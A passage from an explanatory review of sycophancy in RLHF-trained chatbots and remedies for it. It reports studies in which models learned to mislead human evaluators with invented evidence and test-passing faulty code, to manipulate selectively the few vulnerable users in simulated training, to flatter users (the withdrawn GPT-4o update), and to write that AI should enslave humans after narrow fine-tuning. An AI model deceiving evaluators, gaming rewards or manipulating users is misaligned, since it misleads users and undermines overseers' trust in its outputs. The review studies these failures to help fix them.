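Current models differ widely in how often they give undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee's team sent 14 of them 3,298 messages written to draw it out, and the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of seven percentage points. The messages were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so these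 are not rates for everyday use, and none of the models is newer than early 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all collect human preferences, yet some of the Claude models tested almost never gave undeserved agreement, so evaluators' shared errors evidently don't make a sycophantic model inevitable.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Evaluators can also share an error because they all lack the time or skill to check an answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups judged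 answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which.

The team trained the reading model against one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The team had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for them, so it rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students checked code.

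| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators who became less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 90% |

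True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. A developer who relied on human approval would have reported progress each time.

In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, so taking a majority vote would tend to increase the error rate. Their effort had not fallen. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed every test the students thought of.

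When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less, which supports their view that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the programming result did not involve a reward learned from people, so the size of the effect in a current model is uncertain. However, the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being small.

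### Length and a confident tone

People who can't check an answer tend to judge it by its style. In some versions of Sharma's analysis, an authoritative tone predicted people's choices better than agreement with the user did. Wen's team cites earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive or wordy. It also cites a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained on Stack Exchange users' votes gave longer and worse answers. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that reward models often give more weight to length or agreement than to factual correctness.

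Length is the easiest of these biases to check, because a program can count words. Confidence is harder to measure, and it is a fault only when the answer doesn't justify it. Recognising undeserved agreement requires knowing whether the user was right.

### Remedies and what they miss

*Expert evaluators* should catch mistakes in their own field that crowd workers miss, but they can share a professional misconception, and they are laypeople outside their field. Wen's programmers were not novices, yet nine out of ten became less accurate. Wen's team did not compare stronger and weaker evaluators, so the experiment doesn't measure how much additional expertise would help.

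More time helps people find the right answer. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, produced the correct answers to Wen's reading questions. But giving evaluators more time does not necessarily fix the reward. The evaluators whose judgments trained the reward model in the table's first row also had no time limit, and training against that reward model still produced answers that misled more people. These evaluators had judged arguments by humans and GPT-4, not by the model being trained, so the reward model may have failed on unfamiliar arguments. Nobody has shown that careful judgments of the trained model's answers would have prevented this.

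*Tools and AI-written critiques* let evaluators check more in the same time. The programmers in Wen's study could run the code but still missed errors, because they wrote only a few tests and the faulty programs passed them. Wen's team lists several proposals in which a language model criticises answers, writes tests or debates another model, but says that most of this work did not test the methods on subtle, misleading errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better reward models, reports agreement of 93% and 84% on two measures when people worked with a language model and retrieved examples, compared with 81% and 76% when they worked alone. Higher agreement does not establish higher accuracy, however, and people who use the same assistant may all repeat its mistakes.

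Replacing people with AI judges doesn't eliminate shared errors either. Bhattacharjee's team had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rubric included an instruction to avoid contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. After 1,000 training steps with rubrics that promoted 20 such values, a small Llama model gave undeserved agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under rubrics that promoted the opposite values. The team had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that AI judges can introduce a shared error, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

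*Rewards checked against ground truth* have the best evidence behind them, since training on true correctness is what worked for Wen's team. They need an answer key, which rules out most open-ended writing. A partial check can also fail, as the two easy tests did. A model rewarded for correct results can still become more sycophantic elsewhere. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in the final stage of training, which used verifiable rewards, though Yang's team did not isolate the cause.

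*Explicit penalties* subtract points from an answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

penalty = β × ln(F / C), or zero if F is no larger than C

If every sycophantic answer scores 0.405 too high, the penalty subtracts 0.405 from the reward for each one. The paper proposing this penalty does not test it, but cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method needs a program that detects agreement and knowledge of which beliefs are false, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also only returns sycophancy to the reference model's level, which is too high if Yang's team is right that fine-tuned models are already about as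 sycophantic as finished ones.

A developer can also build evaluators' unreliability into the Bradley–Terry model. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* estimates how well each judgment is likely to match what the evaluator really values, and reports that the resulting reward models give more weight to factual accuracy. But this method requires knowing where evaluators are unreliable, and giving their judgments less weight does not correct an error that most of them make.

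### A test with verified answers

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that people working under the same conditions can develop the same bias, which the usual quality checks won't remove because they are based on agreement. For example, if 60% of evaluators prefer the wrong answer, dropping those who disagree with the majority removes the people who were right.

A team can measure the problem on questions with verified answers. It might take 200 questions, pair a correct answer with a plausible wrong one for each, and have five evaluators judge every pair under their normal conditions. Suppose they choose the wrong answer 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, any two evaluators would both be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the questions. If the team finds that two evaluators are both wrong on 18%, the correlation between their errors is

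(0.18 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.43

At that correlation, any number of evaluators together provide no more information than about 2.3 independent ones. If errors were independent, all five evaluators would be wrong together on about one question in 400, so even a handful of such questions in this sample would suggest that they share errors.

Evaluators can also make the same errors just because some questions are hard. To find out whether they also favour answers that flatter the user, the team can have two groups of evaluators choose between the same two answers. The first group sees a prompt in which the user gives no opinion, and the second sees a version in which the user states a belief in the wrong answer. If the first group chooses the wrong answer 20% of the time and the second 35%, the user's stated belief accounts for the extra 15 points. The team can test the effects of length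 and tone the same way, by padding the wrong answer or making it sound more certain. Verdicts on the same question aren't independent, so the team should calculate its margin of error from the variation between questions.

Where most evaluators are wrong, the team should stop collecting votes and use verified answers or a source that evaluators can check. It should also repeat the test with answers from each new version of the model, on questions that both the old and new versions got wrong. Wen's evaluators accepted 41% of these wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, so a team that tested only the old model's answers would have underestimated how often evaluators accepted the new model's mistakes.

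## Learning from the reactions of users

Unlike Wen's readers, users judge answers to their own questions, and they often find out soon afterwards whether the code ran or the recipe worked. They do this for free, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in spring 2025. Paid evaluators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so their preferences may differ from those of everyday users, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

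Users' reactions are the most diffuse corrective signal, because there is usually no second answer to compare with the first and some reactions aren't meant as judgments. A user who keeps chatting, rephrases a question or complains in the next message gives *implicit feedback*, which the developer has to interpret.

### Who reacts

Most users don't rate responses. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Han and colleagues at Meta found that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a "love" reaction, a heart that users add by holding a finger on the message.

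Scale makes up for a low reaction rate, since a billion messages would still bring in a million hearts, but it doesn't correct for differences between users who react and those who don't. Suppose 10% of users enjoy flattery and give a thumbs-up to 5% of flattering answers, while the other 90% dislike it but give a thumbs-down to only 0.2% of them. Out of 100,000 flattering answers, 500 get a thumbs-up and 180 get a thumbs-down. The ratings are then 74% positive even though 90% of users dislike flattery, and collecting more ratings would not change that.

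The lack of a second answer matters less. Han's team took Anthropic's public comparisons of helpfulness, kept one randomly chosen answer from each pair, and labelled it good if evaluators had preferred it and bad if they hadn't. A reward model trained to predict these labels was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But the evaluators had seen both answers, so the test shows only that single labels can work if the judgments behind them are good.

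### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with continued use. If the share of a new user's messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in share, the odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. People who like a chatbot probably both press hearts and come back, so this doesn't establish that earning a heart makes users return.

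The team then trained a classifier on a million messages to estimate the chance that a message would get a heart. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of these messages would have had hearts, so the team raised the share to 10%. It counted every message without a heart as a negative example, although most people who like an answer don't press anything.

The classifier predicted live behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot's model, the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. But the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward refusals. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

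Finally, the team trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on the safety reward, both learned from paid evaluators.

| Weight on hearts | Change in live hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Wrongful refusals | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
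| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The live test used about a million prompts per version, so these gains correspond to roughly 1,100 and 1,280 hearts, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The 28% gain is convincing, but the 9.7% gain barely passes the usual significance test, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

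Han and colleagues put the losses in helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, but the differences in score can be converted into preference rates. A loss of 0.07 corresponds to evaluators preferring the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and a loss of 0.25 to about 56%. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point even at the lower weight. The paper's introduction says the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which overstates how well the version with that gain preserved them.

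The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The classifier learned this pattern, and training the model against the classifier led it to say things like "Bye! Sending Love!" in conversations that weren't over. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

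This is overoptimisation of a correlation that was real in the data. Goodbyes received hearts because satisfied people were leaving, and that reason is absent when the model says goodbye to someone who wants to continue. Han's team suggested counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high, but did not test this.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its longer account, dated 2 May, OpenAI says the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

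A modest extra signal could do this. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, while the thumbs signal scores it 3 points above. The flattering answer is 0.6 points behind overall if thumbs have 10% of the total weight, but 0.2 points ahead if they have 30%. The goblin example above showed how much training can magnify a lead of that size. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

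OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in a trial also seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward agreeable answers when they supply training data, they will probably reward them in a trial too, so the trial was likely to repeat the error.

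Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the numbers were favourable and users had liked it. The company later said this was "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

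Thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause of the failure. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account, it also lists changes to memory and the use of fresher data, and gives as an "early assessment" that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the failure. It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI does not report training the same update without the thumbs ratings, which would be the obvious way to measure how much they contributed.

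OpenAI changed how it approves releases as well as how it trains. It committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the trial results are good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early testing phase that users could opt into. It had not announced this update in advance, and said it would announce even subtle updates in future.

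In its first statement, the company also promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That aim is sensible but hard to train on. Whether a user returns next week depends on many answers and on many things other than the chatbot, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be far harder to predict from individual responses than hearts are.

### Four biases in Meta's character chats

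CharacterFlywheel (Nie et al.), Meta's project on AI characters, trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. The predictions for continuing and thumbs-up agreed well with the reward model learned from paid annotators. The paper still concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable for direct optimisation in reinforcement learning, because of four biases.

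Delayed feedback discourages clarifying questions. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer, but not to the clarifying question before it. A model trained on these ratings therefore favours a long answer over a short question, even if the question made the good answer possible.

*Ending bias* explains Meta's goodbyes. People usually press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so pleasantries get credit for everything that came before. Nie's team connects this to the sycophancy in GPT-4o. The bias appeared separately for thumbs in one Meta product and for hearts in another, which suggests it comes from how people use reactions rather than from a particular button.

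The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs greatly between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. These *inconsistent ratios* let a model predict many reactions correctly by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the answer. *Confounding context* has a similar effect, because a user who was already happy two messages ago is likely to give a thumbs-up whatever the latest answer contains.

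These last two biases should do less damage when training compares answers to the same prompt. If a romantic conversation adds half a point to every answer, that half point disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. But a model that has learned to recognise the kind of conversation may have learned little about the answers, so the remaining differences could be mostly noise. An answer can also turn a neutral chat romantic, which would give it a half-point advantage over answers that don't.

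Nie and colleagues still used the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up, as additional scores in rejection sampling, in which the next version learns to imitate answers chosen by best-of-n sampling. This applies much less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning, since it can only choose among answers that a model has already written. They report that this prevented overoptimisation, but they don't compare versions trained with and without the extra scores.

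### Users who are easier to influence

Approval also varies with how easily a person can be influenced. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users in settings modelled on ordinary use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

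This can happen because a policy can treat users differently. Suppose a manipulative answer raises approval by 50 percentage points among the vulnerable 2% and lowers it by 50 points among the rest. Giving that answer to everyone would cut average approval by 48 points, so training would discourage it. Giving it only to the vulnerable users would raise the average by one point.

Vulnerable users get little protection from being a small group. The exact solution to the training objective applies to each prompt separately, so the best answer to a vulnerable user's message, as measured by the reward, is the same whether such messages are common or rare. Rarity only makes the behaviour slower to learn and harder to notice. A developer who watches average approval would see a small improvement, and one who reads 100 random conversations would expect to find two with vulnerable users.

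The policy needs some clue in the conversation about who is vulnerable. Simulated users may give clearer clues than real ones, and their feedback follows rules that the researchers wrote, so the experiments don't show how common this behavior is in real products. But they give developers a reason to check conversations with people who seem lonely, distressed or very trusting separately, instead of looking only at average results.

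### Follow-up messages and mouse movements

Implicit feedback can be more detailed than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For example, a user who writes "Could you label the y-axis?" has identified a specific fault. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such messages in two public collections of conversations: WildChat, where people used GPT models for everyday tasks, and LMSYS, which comes from the Chatbot Arena website. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, feedback made up more than half of users' later messages, and most of it was negative.

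Praise was rare and not always deserved. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Many of the praised answers in LMSYS came from attempts to bypass the model's safety training, with users congratulating the model for complying. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward the model for complying with some of these attempts.

Finding feedback automatically is also difficult. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in the hand-labelled conversations, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

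Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, using either the complaint or only the original request, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 conversations with rewritten answers. Using the complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test with 80 short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder. For Vicuna, one of the two models, using complaints from WildChat raised the MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered the WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4.

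The team suggests that complaints often contain wishes missing from the original request. A model trained to guess unspoken wishes may then follow a detailed request less closely. A cruder method, which promotes praised answers and suppresses criticised ones, also had mixed results, improving the weaker model in most tests but lowering Vicuna's score on WildBench.

Chang and colleagues tried to learn from people who leave no feedback. They recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid online workers as they read answers from language models. Predictions of which of two answers a worker preferred were right 55% of the time when based on the text alone and 64% when these signals were added. Using the predictions for DPO nearly tripled the average improvement in answer quality across eight models.

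The 64% is probably too high, because the team chose the most useful features from all the data before testing on parts of the same data. The mouse signal also came partly from scrolling through long answers, and reading time measures attention, which a confusing answer can also hold. The workers had agreed to be recorded, and a product would need its users to agree too. For now, this is more an interesting possibility than a usable source of rewards.

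### When a user's verdict can be trusted

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from users' reactions with nobody checking the results. A small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters in most runs, attempted 30 tasks a day. A second model read the simulated users' reactions and decided which attempts had gone well. Each night, the first model trained on those attempts.

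In a simulated online shop, some users who gave up still thanked the model warmly for trying, and an early version of the reader counted their thanks as success. On the first night, three of the five runs with that version trained on one to three of these failures as if they were successes, and they never recovered.

Kongsilp then built a reader that first filtered out reactions that were not clear verdicts on the result. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader mistook for success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs now scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 from training on true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the runs with true outcomes, but Kongsilp did not establish that this caused the decline.

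A better reader of users' reactions couldn't help when the users didn't know the outcome. In a second set of tasks, the model handled customer service requests for simulated customers who couldn't see the database showing whether the model had made the right change. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. The reader understood their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%. Part of that fall had another cause, because the share also fell, to 13%, in runs trained on true outcomes. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance.

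All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed both the shop's users and the reader that had to interpret them. The models were also tiny, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase. The distinction between the two settings is still useful because it doesn't depend on model size. Someone who asks for a poem can judge it on the spot, but someone who asks about a drug interaction usually can't judge the answer, so a thumbs-up there is weak evidence that the answer was right.

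### Four uses for reactions

*Finding faults* is the safest use, because a person can read the conversation before anyone changes the model. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and monitoring that included user feedback exposed the GPT-4o problem within two days of launch. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the answers that drew complaints, so most complaints weren't about refusals. A biased sample does little harm here, because one genuine complaint is enough to start an investigation. But users won't complain about faults they enjoy or can't see.

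*Choosing between models* has some good evidence behind it, mainly Meta's correlation of 0.95. But none of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation may not hold for a model that has learned to exploit the classifier. In the later test, the classifier ranked the three versions in the right order, but it gave its highest score to the one that kept saying goodbye. Han and colleagues recommend using it to stop releases that users would like less, alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. That is sounder than what OpenAI did in April 2025, when it gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts.

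When reactions are only a minor part of the reward, they can change a model's tone in a way that users measurably like. At a weight of 0.1, Meta's model received perhaps 10% more hearts, but it became slightly less helpful and its rate of safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points. That trade-off might suit a companion app but would be a bad one for a medical assistant. Rejection sampling, as in CharacterFlywheel, is a more cautious way to use reactions.

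The evidence is against making user reactions the main reward. In Meta's experiment, the repeated goodbyes appeared even though hearts had less than a quarter of the total weight. Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate people when trained to optimize user feedback. Kongsilp's models, which learned only from attempts that users seemed to approve of, lost most of their gains or ended up worse than they started.

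## Correcting a model with a small targeted set

Users' reactions helped OpenAI notice GPT-4o's flattery within two days, but a thumbs-down doesn't show what a better answer would be. Once developers know what is wrong, they can write examples of what the model should have done and train it on those.

The case for a small targeted set is strongest when a fault is rare and easy to describe. If the fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 30,000 comparisons contains about 30 chances to correct it, and in some of those the evaluator will choose an answer for an unrelated reason. A targeted set of 80 rewritten faulty answers gives 80 chances, all about that fault.

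### From a named fault to a tested fix

The developer first describes the fault specifically enough that two people can check an answer for it and mostly agree. "The chatbot praises a business plan without mentioning a flaw that would make it fail" is specific enough, while "the chatbot flatters people" is too vague. The developer then collects prompts on which the model fails, sets some aside for testing, and has someone write or rewrite answers to the rest. Training is brief; Solaiman and Dennison trained their model on only two passes through their 80 answers.

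Testing should take more effort than training. The developer needs to test the model on the prompts it set aside, and to check for the same fault in other settings, such as feedback on a bad novel or a reckless marathon training plan. It also needs to check that the model still praises good business plans, and to test unrelated abilities to see what the training damaged. A clean result on a small test can mislead, since a model that passes all 100 test prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

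A targeted correction can take several forms:

| Form | What someone writes for the flattering chatbot | How it changes the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A candid reply to a plan, from scratch | The model learns to imitate it |
| Edited answer | The chatbot's own reply, with the undeserved praise replaced | The model imitates the edit, or learns to prefer it to the original |
| Written critique | "You praised the plan but ignored that the rent exceeds the sales" | A model revises the reply using the critique, and training imitates the revision |
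| Preference pairs | A candid and a flattering reply to the same plan, with the candid one marked as better | DPO, or extra training data for the reward model |
| Rule or principle | "Name the most serious weakness before any praise" | People or models follow it when they write or grade answers |
| System prompt | The same rule, placed before every conversation | The model reads it each time, without any training |

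Preference pairs also make up most diffuse signals. They become a targeted correction when someone chooses pairs whose two answers differ mainly in the named fault. Editing an answer produces such a pair, with the edited version preferred and the original rejected. A system prompt is the quickest fix and the easiest to withdraw, which is why OpenAI used one for both GPT-4o and the goblins. However, it leaves the underlying habit in the model.

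### Early results with 80, 100 and 1,000 examples

Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive topics and wrote a position on each. Their position on human characteristics, for example, was that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. For the ten answers aimed at weak spots, they gave their professional writer an outline based on these positions. One of the researchers had written the examples herself in an earlier attempt, and the trained model's output was poor and seemed more biased. The quality of each answer matters in a set this small. The finished set was about 120 kilobytes, which OpenAI put at roughly 0.0000002% of GPT-3's training data.

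Three evaluators then rated answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the position, using five test questions per topic. The largest GPT-3 model improved on every topic, but by very different amounts. Its average rose from 2.55 to 4.35 on human characteristics and from 3.20 to 4.56 on health, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Of the five targeted questions that Solaiman and Dennison published, two are about beauty and likeability and none is about terrorism, which may explain part of the difference.

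The model learned more than the 80 answers themselves, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match in the training set. When a user asked how to treat cancer, the original model recommended a diet and disparaged oncologists, while the trained model said to see a doctor. On 18 tests of general ability, such as arithmetic and word puzzles, the trained model scored within one percentage point of the original on 12 and within three points on the other six.

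Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to check whether any good writing would have the same effect. These models became less toxic than the originals, but the models trained on the 80 answers improved more. Some of that advantage may have come from the format, because the control passages weren't answers to questions. Eighty well-written answers that took no position would have been a stricter control.

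Written critiques had their first well-known success a year later. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had people describe what was wrong with a model's summary. The model used the comment to write several revisions. The team kept the one most similar to the comment, then trained GPT-3 to produce that revision directly from the original text. They reported summaries of roughly human quality after training with 100 such comments. A critique is quicker to write than a full answer and still records the reason for a judgment.

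The best-known result comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. Evaluators judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the rest. A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to a targeted correction. The model was bad at conversations with several turns, so the researchers added 30 example dialogues and retrained it. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

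Zhou and colleagues explained these results with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set can be enough, because it only has to bring out behaviour the model can already produce. Similarly, Solaiman and Dennison had suspected that GPT-3 was drawing on pretraining text that resembled their 80 answers, and they warned that the method might work badly for cultures that appear rarely in the pretraining data.

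Later work supported part of the hypothesis. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words, and that a system prompt with as few as three examples could make an untuned model behave much like a tuned one. But *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra et al., 2024) found that, on tasks such as mathematics, a few fine-tuning examples changed the style of a model's solutions, while its accuracy kept improving with many more. So a small set is a reasonable way to stop a chatbot from praising bad plans if it can already identify their flaws. If it can't, 80 candid replies may only teach it to sound critical.

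### Patches in a product

This method is well suited to a fault in Meta's character chatbots, which often answered Hindi messages in English or added unrequested translations. Nie and colleagues collected failures from live traffic and built examples from them for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They also found that the reward model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts, so they collected extra preference pairs to correct it. On a deliberately hard test set, wrong-language replies fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%.

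The correction to the reward model was probably important. If the reward model had kept its bias, later reinforcement learning could have pushed the policy back towards English. Nie's team doesn't report the size of the sets or test the parts of the fix separately, so it isn't clear how much each part contributed. Language choice is also an unusually easy behaviour to correct, because the right language is rarely in doubt and the model could already write Hindi.

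The team corrected two other named faults less completely. The model overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", and 37% of its responses had broken formatting. The team wrote a program that cleaned these habits out of the training conversations, which reduced repetitive phrases by 60%. The model also sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Changes to the DPO loss and a penalty on long answers cut these loops by 57.8%. These fixes changed the training data or the objective instead of adding demonstrations.

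### Repairing a model after narrow training

A small set can also undo damage caused by another set. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected group of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in models damaged this way.

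This is encouraging for a developer who discovers that a recent training set was bad, but it may not apply to older habits. These models had behaved well shortly before, so the repair only had to restore that behaviour. Sycophancy is older, since Yang's team found much of it in models before any post-training.

### Ten faults and a team of automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the broadest recent test, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by giving the whole procedure to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten faults, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on any test questions. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton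 (2026) describe a similar agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training).

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. On each, they measured the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 64% of one gap and 16% of another scores √(0.64 × 0.16), or 32%. A method that closes one gap completely and leaves another untouched scores zero, so agents had no reason to fix a fault in only one of its settings.

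| Fault | What the model did wrong | Median number of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape the text | 300 |
| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information where it shouldn't | 350 |
| Deception | Said things it knew to be false when under pressure | 430–470 |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 430–470 |
| Power seeking | Took harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 430–470 |
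| Jailbreaks | Complied with disguised harmful requests | 900 |
| Reward hacking | Pursued a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wanted | 1,000 |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 1,490 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it didn't know | 2,010 |
| Hallucination | Made claims that the source didn't support | 2,800 |

The medians cover all the methods the agents proposed, including bad ones. For most faults, methods with more examples did not score higher, but for power seeking they clearly did.

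For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case they also held in Petri, an audit in which another model talks to the trained one for several turns and tries to provoke the fault. These checks are more informative than the scores the agents were trying to raise, because each winner was the best of about 150 attempts and some of its lead will have been luck.

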